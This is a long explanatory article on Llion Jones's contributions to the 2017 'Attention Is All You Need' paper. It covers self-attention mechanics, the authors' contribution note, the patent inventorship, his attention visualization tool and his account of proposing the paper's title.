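# Llion Jones's part in "Attention Is All You Need" and the naming of the paper

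## What was the 2017 paper, and how did Llion Jones join it?

The Transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models, including ChatGPT's. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a system for translating between languages. Llion Jones, a Welsh computer scientist then at Google Research, is one of the paper's eight authors. By March 2024, when the chipmaker NVIDIA brought seven of the eight together on stage in California, the paper had more than 100,000 citations.

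### The problem with recurrent networks

In 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word) and computes a new summary at each step from the previous summary and the current word. The best-known kind is the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", which has gates that control how much of the old summary survives each step. The system behind Google Translate from 2016 had eight LSTM layers for reading the source sentence and eight more for writing the translation.

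This design is slow to train. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does many calculations at once, but a recurrent network must finish word 99 before it starts word 100. Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by training on many sentences at the same time, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that long sentences take up more memory, so fewer of them fit.

In practice, the summary also gradually loses information about distant words. If word 3 matters for the meaning of word 40, some information about it has to survive 37 updates of the summary, and the corrections made during training have to travel the same path backwards.

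Researchers already had partial remedies for both problems. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation system. Attention computes each output as a weighted average of other items, with weights set by how well the items match. It let the half of the system that writes the translation draw on every source word directly, whereas earlier systems had only one final summary to work from. But the system still used a recurrent network, so it was still slow.

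Other groups had replaced recurrence with convolution, a layer that combines each position with its near neighbours. Convolution handles all positions at once, which solves the speed problem. It helps less with linking distant words, because that takes a chain of operations that gets longer as the gap between the words grows. The chain's length grows in proportion to the gap in ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system from 2017, and with the logarithm of the gap in ByteNet, a rival design.

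### How self-attention works

Self-attention is attention among the positions of a single sequence. A system translating "The dog slept because it was tired" into German has to render "it" as *er*, because the German word for dog is masculine. The network's representation of "it" therefore needs to contain some information about "dog".

Each word enters the layer as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the paper's standard model. The layer multiplies that vector by three matrices learned in training to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query for "it" with the key of every word in the sentence by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The new vector for "it" is the weighted average of all seven value vectors.

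Suppose "dog" scores 3, "slept" scores 1 and the other five words score 0. Softmax raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "dog" about 72% of the weight, "slept" about 10%, and the rest just under 4% each. The new vector for "it" therefore consists mostly of the value for "dog", no matter how many words separate them.

The paper's formula does this for the whole sentence in one go:

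$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the words, stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then their dot product has variance $d_k$. Without the division, a typical score for keys of length 64 would be around 8 in size, and scores that large can make softmax put nearly all the weight on one word. The gradients used in training are then close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this is why unscaled dot products do badly with long keys, but they did not test it separately.

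Averaging several words produces a blend that is less distinct than any one of them. The paper addresses this by running several attention computations, called attention heads, in parallel within each layer, each with its own matrices. The standard model has eight heads, each working with vectors of length 64, and the layer joins their outputs back into one vector of length 512. Because each head is narrow, the eight together take about as much computing as one full-width head would.

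The paper compares the three kinds of layer by how their costs grow, where *n* is the number of words, *d* the length of each word's vector and *k* the number of neighbours that a convolution covers:

| Layer | Work per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |
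| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | constant | log*ₖ*(*n*) |

The logarithm in the last row holds for convolutions that skip positions, as ByteNet's do. For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of length 512, self-attention needs roughly a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer, ignoring constant factors. Once the text has more words than the vector length, here 512, the *n*² term makes self-attention need more computation than the recurrent layer, but this hardly mattered for translating single sentences.

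A weighted average also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same result for each word. The team added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position.

### The encoder and the decoder

The 2017 Transformer has an encoder and a decoder, like most translation systems of the time. The encoder turns the source sentence into a set of vectors, one per word. The decoder produces the translation one word at a time, using the words it has already produced as further input. Both are stacks of six layers. The encoder's layers apply self-attention to the source sentence. The decoder's layers apply it to the translation so far, then use a second attention step to draw on the encoder's output.

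In training, the Transformer's decoder has the correct translation from the start, so it can work on every position at once. To stop it from copying the next word, the team set the scores for all later words to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. At inference, the translation does not yet exist, so the decoder still has to produce it word by word. Vaswani and colleagues list "making generation less sequential" among their goals for later work.

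### How the team formed

The idea of doing without recurrence came from Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google engineer who worked on language understanding. In 2016, he and three colleagues published a model for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model used attention with no recurrent network, and matched or beat LSTMs with about a tenth of the parameters (the numbers a network learns). Uszkoreit suspected that the same approach would be enough for translation. Most specialists would have disagreed, including his father, Hans Uszkoreit, a well-known computational linguist.

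According to Steven Levy's March 2024 account in *Wired*, Illia Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani took up the idea and wrote a design document with Uszkoreit. It was titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks" and included a picture of six characters from the *Transformers* toy and film franchise. NVIDIA reported that Aidan Gomez, another author, told the audience at the 2024 event that the ambition to handle every kind of data was there "on day zero". Gomez joined too late to have seen this himself, but the words "Various Tasks" in the document's title suggest that the founders did have more than translation in mind.

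Niki Parmar and Jones joined next. Jones is from north Wales, according to the University of Birmingham's *Seven honorary degree recipients for 25/26 summer graduations*. He earned a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence and computer science at Birmingham in 2008 and a master's in advanced computer science in 2009, according to *Transforming our everyday*, an article in the university's alumni magazine, Old Joe. He then went to Google as a software engineer. DLD's *Llion Jones*, a speaker profile from a Munich technology conference, gives the year as 2011, but other accounts give 2012. He later moved to Google Research, where Polosukhin was his manager.

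Jones first heard of self-attention from a colleague, Mat Kelcey, and later joined the project. He then described the project to Kelcey, who doubted that it would work. This doubt was reasonable at the time, because attention had worked well as an addition to recurrent networks, but there was little evidence that it could replace them in a task as demanding as translation.

Jones joined through a conversation with a colleague, when the project already had its central idea and a written plan but not yet a model that beat the competition. He later described the project's beginnings on a podcast as "a bunch of people talking over lunch", according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones*, which takes the quote from automatic captions.

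The last three to join were Łukasz Kaiser, Gomez and Noam Shazeer, all at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. Kaiser had already helped design the Extended Neural GPU, a convolutional network also meant to reduce sequential computation. Shazeer had led work on a translation system that held the best English–German score for a single model until the Transformer beat it. The paper credits all eight as equal contributors, with a footnote on what each did. By the time it appeared, Polosukhin no longer gave a Google address, and a note records that he did his part while at Google Research.

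### From the deadline to the poster session

The team was aiming for the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), which had a submission deadline of 19 May. The paper went up on arXiv, a public preprint server, on 12 June. On 31 August, Uszkoreit announced the design on Google's research blog in *Transformer* (2017), which still placed recurrent networks "at the core of the leading approaches" to language. The authors presented their poster at the conference in Long Beach, California, on 6 December.

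Their main result was a BLEU score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation. BLEU measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with human translations of the same text by counting the short runs of words they share, and higher is better. The best earlier score on this test was 26.36, from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. The Transformer, a single model, beat that score by just over 2 points. Training took 3.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs.

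That score belongs to the big model, the larger of the paper's two main models, with about 213 million parameters. The base model is better evidence that Transformers take little computing to train. It has about 65 million parameters and scored 27.3, higher than every earlier system, after only 12 hours on the same machine. The team estimated that it needed about a third of the computing of the rival with the lowest figure they give. The big model used far less computing than the ensembles did, but more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S model. These computing figures are rough, since the team multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each.

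On English to French, the base model scored 38.1, below all the earlier systems in the comparison. The big model set a record for a single model, but its reported score depends on the version of the paper. Vaswani and colleagues report 41.0 in the conference proceedings, slightly below the best ensemble's 41.29. The version now on arXiv gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table, which would put the model ahead of the ensemble, but still gives 41.0 in the running text.

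The German figure also varies between sources. The abstract on the conference's website gives 27.5 BLEU, a lead of just over 1 point, for a model with 165 million parameters. Neither of the two main models in the published paper is that size. The web abstract apparently comes from an earlier draft, so 28.4 is the figure to use.

To find out which parts of a model contribute to its score, researchers run ablations, experiments that remove part of the model and measure how the score changes. In one such test, the team replaced the base model's eight attention heads with a single wide one, and the score on a separate set of German sentences fell from 25.8 to 24.9.

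## What does the paper itself say each author did?

An asterisk after each author's name refers to a contribution note of about 120 words at the foot of the paper's first page. The note begins "Equal contribution. Listing order is random." and then describes what each of the eight authors did, in six sentences that use their first names. One sentence, 18 words long, is about Jones alone.

### The entries

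The paper first describes the work of Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and "started the effort to evaluate this idea". Vaswani, with Polosukhin, designed and implemented the first Transformer models. That is the only contribution listed for Polosukhin, but Vaswani was also "crucially involved in every aspect of this work".

Shazeer's entry is the most technical. He proposed scaled dot-product attention (the formula with $\sqrt{d_k}$), several attention heads, and "the parameter-free position representation". The last is the sine and cosine pattern, which has no parameters because it comes from a fixed formula. The three proposals differed in novelty and importance. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that dot-product attention already existed without the scaling factor. Their results hardly changed when they replaced the fixed position values with learned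 ones, but the score fell when they cut the eight heads to one. The entry ends by calling Shazeer "the other person involved in nearly every detail", which puts him alongside Vaswani.

Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", meaning versions of the network with some part changed. She did this in both the team's original code and tensor2tensor, the Google library that replaced it.

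Jones's sentence comes next and begins "Llion also experimented with novel model variants". The "also" refers back to Parmar, so the two shared this line of work. Parmar probably did more of it, since her entry has four verbs and the word "countless", while his has only "experimented". The word "novel" is weak evidence that Jones tried the more unusual designs while Parmar tuned the promising ones.

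The rest of the sentence says that Jones was responsible for "our initial codebase", efficient inference (getting a trained model to translate quickly) and visualizations (pictures of the attention weights). "Responsible for" could mean that he wrote most of the code, or that he kept it in order while others added to it. Vaswani and Polosukhin implemented the first models and Parmar built variants in the original codebase, so at least four people probably wrote code before tensor2tensor existed. The note is therefore good evidence that Jones was in charge of the first code, but it does not support the claim that he wrote the first Transformer.

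The final sentence is about both Kaiser and Gomez, who spent "countless long days" designing parts of tensor2tensor and writing it, "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Tensor2tensor replaced an "earlier codebase", which is presumably the "initial" one in Jones's entry and the "original" one in Parmar's.

### Equal contribution and random order

In machine learning, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did the most, and the last often belongs to a senior researcher. "Attention Is All You Need" lists Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar, Uszkoreit, Jones, Gomez, Kaiser and Polosukhin, in that order. According to Levy in *Wired*, an early draft listed Shazeer first, which surprised him, and the authors decided to "sabotage" the convention of ranking contributors.

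Jones's fifth place in the author list is therefore no measure of how much he did, and neither is Vaswani's first place. Researchers usually cite a paper by its first author, though, so the Transformer paper appears as "Vaswani et al." in most of the literature.

Jones comes sixth within the note itself, where the entries seem to run from the idea, through the design, to the code. They do not follow the order in which people joined, since Shazeer was among the last three to arrive but his entry comes before Parmar's and Jones's. Treating this order as a ranking would also be a mistake.

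"Equal contribution" is harder to interpret than "random". The authors either ordered their names randomly or did not, but judging contributions equal would require a common measure for an idea, a month of experiments and a code library, which the note doesn't include. The note also describes a broader role for Vaswani and Shazeer than for anyone else. The most sensible reading is that the eight agreed to share the credit equally and not rank themselves. Jones is then as much an author of the Transformer paper as the others, but he did not necessarily have an equal hand in each of its ideas.

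### How good is the note as evidence?

The note is more credible because the authors wrote it in 2017, before the Transformer was famous and before they had much reason to compete for credit. All eight were also named on the paper, so any of them could have objected to an entry they thought was wrong.

The note's wording is the same in the conference proceedings, the arXiv version of 6 December 2017 and the last arXiv version, although the authors changed the English-to-French score between versions.

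The abstract of the December arXiv version reports an extra experiment, on working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, which is missing from the abstract in the proceedings version by Vaswani and colleagues. The authors did not add this work to the note, so the note is a summary of who did what in the main project rather than a full, up-to-date log.

The note also gives no hours, percentages or dates. It does not identify who chose the title, drafted the text or drew the diagrams, though Levy credits the diagrams to Gomez. None of the eight authors' entries mentions writing, so its absence from Jones's entry is no evidence that he wrote nothing. The note cannot confirm or contradict any later account of who came up with the title.

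Some entries use emphatic words. Vaswani was "crucially" involved, Parmar tested "countless" variants, and Kaiser and Gomez improved results "greatly". Jones's and Uszkoreit's entries have no such words. Uszkoreit started the project, so plain wording is clearly not a sign of a small contribution. It may only reflect who drafted which sentence.

### Jones's entry in standard categories

Many journals now ask for contributions in a fixed vocabulary called CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy. It has 14 roles, and it became a formal US standard in 2022, five years after the Transformer paper. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, from the standards body that maintains the list, defines each role in a sentence or two. "Software" covers everything from designing programs to testing existing code. "Investigation" means doing the research, and in particular performing the experiments. "Methodology"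 includes the "creation of models". Translating Jones's entry into these roles is a useful test of how much information it contains:

| Jones's entry | Nearest CRediT role | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| "novel model variants" | Investigation, perhaps methodology | Whether he devised the variants or mainly tested them |
| "our initial codebase" | Software | How much of the code he wrote himself |
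| Efficient inference | Software, perhaps methodology | Whether he found a new method or made existing code faster |
| Visualizations | Visualization | Which pictures he made |

The two cases of "perhaps methodology" matter most for judging Jones's part. The note could mean that he helped to design the model by devising new variants or a new inference method, or that he mainly did engineering, running tests and speeding up code.

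The software role also does little to set Jones apart. By the note's wording, Vaswani, Polosukhin, Parmar, Kaiser and Gomez would get it too, which makes six of the eight authors. One role can go to several people, according to NISO's *For researchers*. Visualization is the only role to which Jones alone has an obvious claim based on the note. But if Levy is right about the diagrams, Gomez would qualify too, since the definition covers visual presentation in the published work generally.

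Journals can ask authors to add a degree to each role ("lead", "equal" or "supporting"), though this is optional and not part of the standard. Jones's responsibility for the first codebase isn't enough to mark him as "lead" for software, because the role would cover the whole paper, including tensor2tensor, where Kaiser and Gomez did much of the work. The note doesn't support marking him "equal" either, because its "equal contribution" refers to each person's work as a whole and not to any single role.

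Jones's entry has no counterpart for the other roles, such as conceptualization (forming the goals of the research) and the two writing roles. A blank here means only that the note has no information, whereas on a real CRediT form it would suggest that he did not do those things. NISO also recommends that contributors agree on the roles and get the chance to confirm them, and an outsider working from one sentence cannot replace that step.

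### The inventors on Google's patent

Google also patented the design. The US patent *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) lists the same eight people as inventors, including "Llion Owen Jones". Google filed the first provisional application in this patent family on 23 May 2017, four days after the conference deadline and almost three weeks before the paper appeared on arXiv. A related Canadian patent (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) lists the same inventors in the same order.

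That order is Shazeer, Gomez, Kaiser, Uszkoreit, Jones, Parmar, Polosukhin, Vaswani. Jones is fifth again, presumably by coincidence. Shazeer is first, as he was in the early draft of the paper. Given the dates, Google's lawyers may have worked from such a draft, but this is a guess.

Inventorship has a stricter legal meaning than authorship. Each joint inventor must generally contribute to the conception of the invention, according to *Joint Inventorship* (2022), a section of the US patent office's manual. Conception means forming the idea, not building something that carries out another person's idea. If Jones had only written and maintained code for other people's design, he should not have been listed as an inventor. His listing is therefore some evidence that he contributed at least one idea, a question the contribution note doesn't settle. Such an idea may have come from his work on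 "novel model variants."

However, one good suggestion about one claim would have been enough to make Jones a joint inventor. (Claims are the numbered statements that define what a patent protects, and this patent has 18.) Joint inventors need not make the same type or amount of contribution, and each needs to contribute to only one claim. The USPTO manual cites a 2018 case about a dog harness, in which the court held that a person who had suggested a figure-eight loop should have been named on the patent because the loop was an essential feature.

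The rules are also hard to apply. In a 1972 decision quoted by the law firm Finnegan, a court called joint inventorship "one of the muddiest concepts" in patent law. US law requires joint inventors to make an oath, with some exceptions, and has a procedure for correcting an inventor list that names the wrong people or omits someone. The list is a formal statement by the applicants, but a court can find it wrong.

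The patent's main weakness as evidence about Jones is that it does not connect any claim to a person. Shazeer and colleagues mention shorter inference times among the design's advantages, which is close to one of the four items in Jones's entry, but they do not attribute this or any other part to an individual. The match between the two lists of eight is not strong confirmation either, because it would be expected if all eight had contributed ideas, but also if the lawyers had started from the paper's author list and seen no reason to remove anyone.

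## What did Jones's share of the work involve?

The contribution note lists Jones's work on model variants, the first codebase, efficient inference and visualizations. The visualizations are the easiest to trace, because another researcher later built on Jones's tool for viewing attention and named him as its designer. For the other three, the paper and its released code are good evidence of what the team did but mostly don't separate Jones's work from his colleagues'.

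### Model variants

The single-head model was one of 18 variants of the base model that Vaswani and colleagues report. They scored all 18 on English-to-German sentences from 2013, the development set they used for making choices. The headline scores came from a separate 2014 set. If every variant took 12 hours to train, as the base model did, training all 18 would have taken nine days on one eight-GPU machine.

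A selection of the results:

| Change to the base model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 5.01 | 25.4 |
| Keys of length 16 instead of 64 | 5.16 | 25.1 |
| Two layers per stack instead of six | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| Eight layers per stack | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Feed-forward networks twice as wide | 4.75 | 26.2 |
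| No dropout | 5.77 | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| Learned position values | 4.92 | 25.7 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely tokens. The feed-forward network in every layer processes each word's vector separately. Dropout sets some numbers to zero at random during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its training sentences. Label smoothing trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the correct one.

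Cutting each stack to two layers lowered the BLEU score the most, by 2.1 points. The paper gives only one score per variant, with no margin of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. For example, the eight-layer model has slightly better perplexity than the base model, but its BLEU score is 0.3 points lower. The mismatch between perplexity and BLEU is easier to explain for label smoothing, which makes the model's predictions less confident. This worsens perplexity but improves the translations.

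Most of these variants change a single setting. The tests of attention heads change both the number of heads and the length of their keys and values, because the team wanted to keep the amount of computation constant. A single head has keys and values of length 512, while each of 32 heads has keys and values of length 16. The lower score with 32 heads may come from the short keys rather than the number of heads, especially since eight heads with keys of length 16 scored even lower.

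The paper doesn't say who ran any of these experiments. Most of them change only a size or a strength, which sounds more like Parmar's tuning than Jones's "novel" variants. Unusual designs that failed would probably not have reached the paper. The table also includes no model with convolutions, although the team had tried them. The published results may therefore leave out most of Jones's own experiments.

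Jones has described ablation in general terms. In a talk titled "Transformer Anecdotes", which Antoine Buteau quotes from automatic captions, he said the idea is to start "taking parts of the network out" and see how much worse it gets. AI Week's conference page, *Transformer Anecdotes* (2026), lists a talk with the same title for 19 May 2026. If this is the same talk, Jones was speaking nine years after the experiments. In the quoted remark, he explains why researchers run ablations but doesn't identify any that he ran himself.

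### The first codebase and its replacement

Besides defining the network, the code for a translation model has to split the text into tokens, group sentences into batches, run the training, save copies of the model and score its translations.

The published settings give a sense of the detail involved. The English–German data had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each batch had about 25,000 tokens in each language, from sentences of similar length. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, rose steadily for 4,000 steps and then fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. For the base model, the paper's formula gives a peak of about 0.0007 and a final value of about 0.00014. The team saved a copy of this model every ten minutes and averaged the last five copies to produce the final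 one.

A bug in any of this could easily look like a flaw in the design. For example, if the code failed to hide later words from the decoder during training, the model would learn to copy the next word. It would do extremely well in training and then produce nonsense at inference, when there is no next word to copy. Many specialists doubted the idea the team was testing, so the team needed code it could trust before it could blame a bad result on the design.

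However, the settings above are those of the final system. Vaswani and colleagues say the code they used to train and evaluate their models is in tensor2tensor. Jones's code must have done broadly the same jobs, but they report no scores for it.

There are two accounts of how the better code came about. The contribution note credits Kaiser and Gomez's work on tensor2tensor. Levy's 2024 article in *Wired* emphasizes Shazeer, who wrote his own version of the team's code after joining and got much better results with it. The note does not mention his rewrite.

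Both accounts could be right. Shazeer may have worked out improvements in his own version that Kaiser and Gomez then built into tensor2tensor, or he may have written his version within the library. The note is the better evidence of which code replaced the first codebase because it was written at the time. It's harder to say who deserves credit for the better results, because a rewrite usually changes the model as well as the code, and the paper has no experiment comparing the old code with the new.

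On either account, the team replaced Jones's codebase before producing the published scores. Parmar tested variants in it, so its replacement doesn't mean the code was poor. A first codebase is for finding out which ideas are worth developing.

Jones also worked on the replacement library. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), which describes it, has 13 authors, including Jones and every other Transformer author except Polosukhin. Vaswani is listed first and the rest are in alphabetical order, so Jones's position doesn't show how much he did. He wrote the library's attention viewer.

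### Efficient inference

At each step of a translation, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, adds it to the translation and runs the decoder again. But a likely first word sometimes leads to a poor sentence.

Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial translations at once. The team used a beam of four. The model scores every possible next token for each of the four, which gives about 148,000 candidates with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens. The search then keeps the best four and repeats.

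Ranking candidates by probability alone would favour short translations, since each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. The team corrected for this with a length penalty from Google's earlier translation system:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\log P}{\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of the whole translation, *n* is its length in tokens, and $\alpha$, which the team set to 0.6, is the strength of the correction. Suppose a translation of 10 tokens has a log probability of −5.0 and one of 12 tokens has −5.3. The shorter one is more probable, but the longer one ranks higher because its score is about −2.84, compared with about −2.89 for the shorter one.

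Vaswani and colleagues chose the beam size and the penalty by testing values on the development set. They limited each translation to 50 tokens more than the source sentence, and stopped earlier where possible. For their later experiment on sentence structure, where the outputs are much longer than the inputs, they used a beam of 21 and allowed 300 extra tokens. Fast inference also helped the research, because the team had to translate the whole development set to get a BLEU score for any variant.

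The obvious way to run the decoder wastes a lot of work because it reprocesses every earlier position each time it produces a token. It processes one position for the first token, two for the second, and so on, so a 30-token translation requires processing 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465 positions.

Most of this repetition is unnecessary. The decoder's self-attention never uses later words, so adding a word to the end does not change the keys and values of the earlier ones. The program can store those keys and values, which is called caching, and process only the newest position at each step. This reduces the total from 465 positions to 30, or from 1,860 to about 120 with a beam of four.

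The model still has to compare the new word's query with the stored keys, so each head in each decoder layer makes 465 comparisons over the whole translation, instead of the 4,960 it would make without caching. Caching takes memory, because the base model has to store 6,144 numbers for every token of every partial translation, a 512-number key and a 512-number value in each of six layers. Even with caching, the 30 steps have to run one after another.

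A recurrent decoder has no such problem, because its summary already includes information from earlier steps. The difference confused at least one user of OpenNMT, another translation toolkit, who asked in a forum thread, *Question about the implementation of decoding*, how a Transformer could work if the program gave it only the latest token. The answer was that the decoder caches the earlier steps. OpenNMT could store either the earlier inputs or the finished keys and values, and storing the keys and values was faster because it avoided recomputing them.

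There is little evidence that Jones's "efficient inference" was caching. The documentation for Tensor2Tensor's *_fast_decode()* covers greedy decoding, beam search and the length penalty, but does not mention who wrote the function. Tensor2Tensor also lacked caching at first, so it recomputed the whole sequence for each new token until a later release fixed this.

At least three explanations are consistent with both Jones's credit and this history. His original code may have used caching, which the team lost when it changed libraries. He may have added caching to tensor2tensor himself. Or he may have sped up inference in some other way, for instance by translating many sentences at once or stopping the search early. The paper reports no translation speeds, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

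Jones's later comments on speed don't settle the question either. In the talk quoted by Buteau, he said, "We literally designed the transformer to work as fast as possible" on the hardware of the time. "We" refers to the whole team, and the paper supports the general point. Dot-product attention is much faster in practice than the main alternative, which computes each score with a small neural network, because dot products can use highly optimized code for multiplying matrices.

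### The attention viewer

The paper's appendix has three figures showing attention in the encoder. In each figure, lines connect words, with a different colour for each attention head.

In the first figure, several heads in the fifth of the six layers link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase. The second figure is about anaphora resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. In a sentence that begins "The Law will never be perfect, but its application should be just", two heads, also in the fifth layer, link "its" to "Law", much as "it" is linked to "dog" in the earlier example of self-attention. The third figure shows two heads whose patterns seem to follow the structure of the sentence in different ways.

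Vaswani and colleagues present this as a side benefit of self-attention, which "could yield more interpretable models". They word the claim fairly carefully, saying that the two heads are "apparently" involved in anaphora resolution. The figures show a small, hand-picked sample of the heads, of which the base model has 48 in its encoder alone.

Later research suggests that an attention head that links "its" to "Law" in one sentence may do something quite different in others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built to study attention heads across a wide range of text. They looked at a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line. The same head also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joined the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". In their experience,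 a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Attention weights show where a model's attention goes, but they do not necessarily explain its predictions directly, as the PyPI page for *BertViz*, a later attention viewer, warns.

The clearest credit to Jones comes from Jesse Vig, the developer of BertViz, who was then at the Palo Alto Research Center. Vig's *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) cites Jones for a viewer designed specifically for the Transformer's many heads. The viewer first appeared with the 2017 paper and came out as part of tensor2tensor. Jones's tool therefore very probably produced the figures in the paper's appendix. The diagrams that Levy credits to Gomez are presumably the paper's drawings of the network design.

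Earlier visualization tools often displayed each attention pattern as a separate grid of shaded squares, which becomes impractical with many heads. Vig (2019) points out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* that BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each and so produces 384 patterns for every input. Jones solved this by laying the patterns of several heads in a layer on top of each other.

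The "head view" in BertViz closely follows Jones's original. It lists the words in two columns and draws lines from each word on the left to the words it attends to on the right, with thicker lines for larger weights. The user can pick a layer, switch heads on and off, and select a single word. Vig adapted the viewer from translation models to BERT, which has only an encoder, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model that has only a decoder. He also added two views, one that shows all the layers and heads at once and another that shows how individual numbers in the queries and keys produce a weight.

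Vig used the head view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. He gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and let it continue. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used the same view to find a GPT-2 head that mostly attends to the previous token.

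All of these sources credit Jones, but they are not four independent accounts, because Vig wrote or co-wrote the three papers and developed BertViz. Vig was not on the Transformer team and may have relied partly on the contribution note. He had worked closely with the code, though, and the package page still describes the head view as based on the "excellent" tool "by Llion Jones".

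## Where did the title come from, and does it describe the model?

Jones says he proposed the title and took its wording from a Beatles song. The contribution note doesn't mention the title, so the evidence comes from statements Jones and his co-authors made about six years later or more.

### Jones's accounts

In April 2023, a Twitter thread about the eight authors' careers repeated Jones's claim, apparently a joke, that writing the title was the most meaningful contribution to the paper. That July, Jones told the Financial Times that the title was a nod to "All You Need Is Love". The article does not say who suggested it.

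Levy's March 2024 article in *Wired* is the fullest account. A couple of nights before the deadline, Uszkoreit realized that the paper still had no title. Jones pointed out that the team had rejected the field's standard methods, especially LSTMs, in favour of a single technique, attention, and he suggested adapting the title of the Beatles song "All You Need Is Love". "It literally took five seconds of thought," he told Levy. He didn't expect the others to use it.

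Jones added a technical reason the same month, at NVIDIA's event in California. The team had recently begun removing parts of the model and expected each removal to hurt it, but "to our surprise it started getting better", as NVIDIA quotes him. NVIDIA's short report does not identify the parts. The Chinese-language news site BlockTempo published a longer, translated record of the discussion, in which Jones says that he came up with the title and that the discarded parts included all of the model's convolutions.

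These accounts are consistent. The wording came from the song, and the ablations gave the team grounds to claim that attention was "all" a model needed. Jones could plausibly have thought of the pun in five seconds if the team had already reached that conclusion through several weeks of experiments.

Jones emphasized different things to different audiences. In *Wired* he described the rejected method mainly as the LSTM, while on stage he described it as convolution. But the team had set out to do without recurrence from the start, so by May 2017 only the removal of convolutions was new. That removal also mattered more for the title, which would have been wrong for a model that still relied on convolutions.

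Puns on the Beatles are common in academic writing. Tjepkema (2026), in *How science gets by with a little help from the Beatles*, found 2,237 article titles or parts of titles that repeat the band's song titles or lyrics exactly, and 963 cases of wordplay like Jones's. Machine learning already had a similar title in "All you need is a good init", a paper on choosing a network's starting weights that Dmytro Mishkin and Jiri Matas released in 2015. There is no evidence that Jones drew on it, and in the interviews he mentions only the song.

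### What the co-authors have said

None of the other seven authors seems to have given a separate account of who proposed the title. The best indirect support for Jones's claim is that he made it on stage at the NVIDIA event in front of six of them. Parmar had to miss the event. BlockTempo's translation records no objection, and Vaswani, who spoke next, talked about the convolutions.

Silence on a celebratory panel is weak evidence, since few people would interrupt one to argue about a title. Levy's article is slightly stronger evidence. He interviewed all eight authors, and his story includes Uszkoreit in the scene, so some of it may have come from Uszkoreit. Most of the other authors were also working on the paper that week and could easily have contradicted the claim. Jones very probably did propose the title, though the details of the scene depend mostly on his memory.

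Jones did not name the network itself. The name "transformer" was already in the title of the design document that Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Polosukhin wrote before Jones joined. Uszkoreit told Levy that they chose it because the mechanism would transform the information it took in, and that he had owned two Transformer toys as a small child. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* credits Jones with coining the name, but VentureBeat may have confused it with the title of the paper.

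When Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, asked the panel who had thought of the name, Uszkoreit answered first and said they had picked it fairly casually. In BlockTempo's version, Shazeer then listed "Yaakov" among the names he had considered. This is perhaps a garbled reference to Jakob Uszkoreit, which is a reason to be careful with the translation.

### The missing experiment

The published ablations include no model with convolutions, so nobody outside the team can check how much removing them helped. Jones's account also leaves the size of the improvement unclear. In NVIDIA's English quote, he says the model "started getting better", but in the Chinese translation, he says removing the convolutions worked much better.

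According to BlockTempo, Vaswani said on stage that the team had started with a bare framework, added things to it, including convolutions, and later removed the convolutions, though he qualified the last step with "I guess". His remark supports Jones's account of the removal, but not his claim that the results improved.

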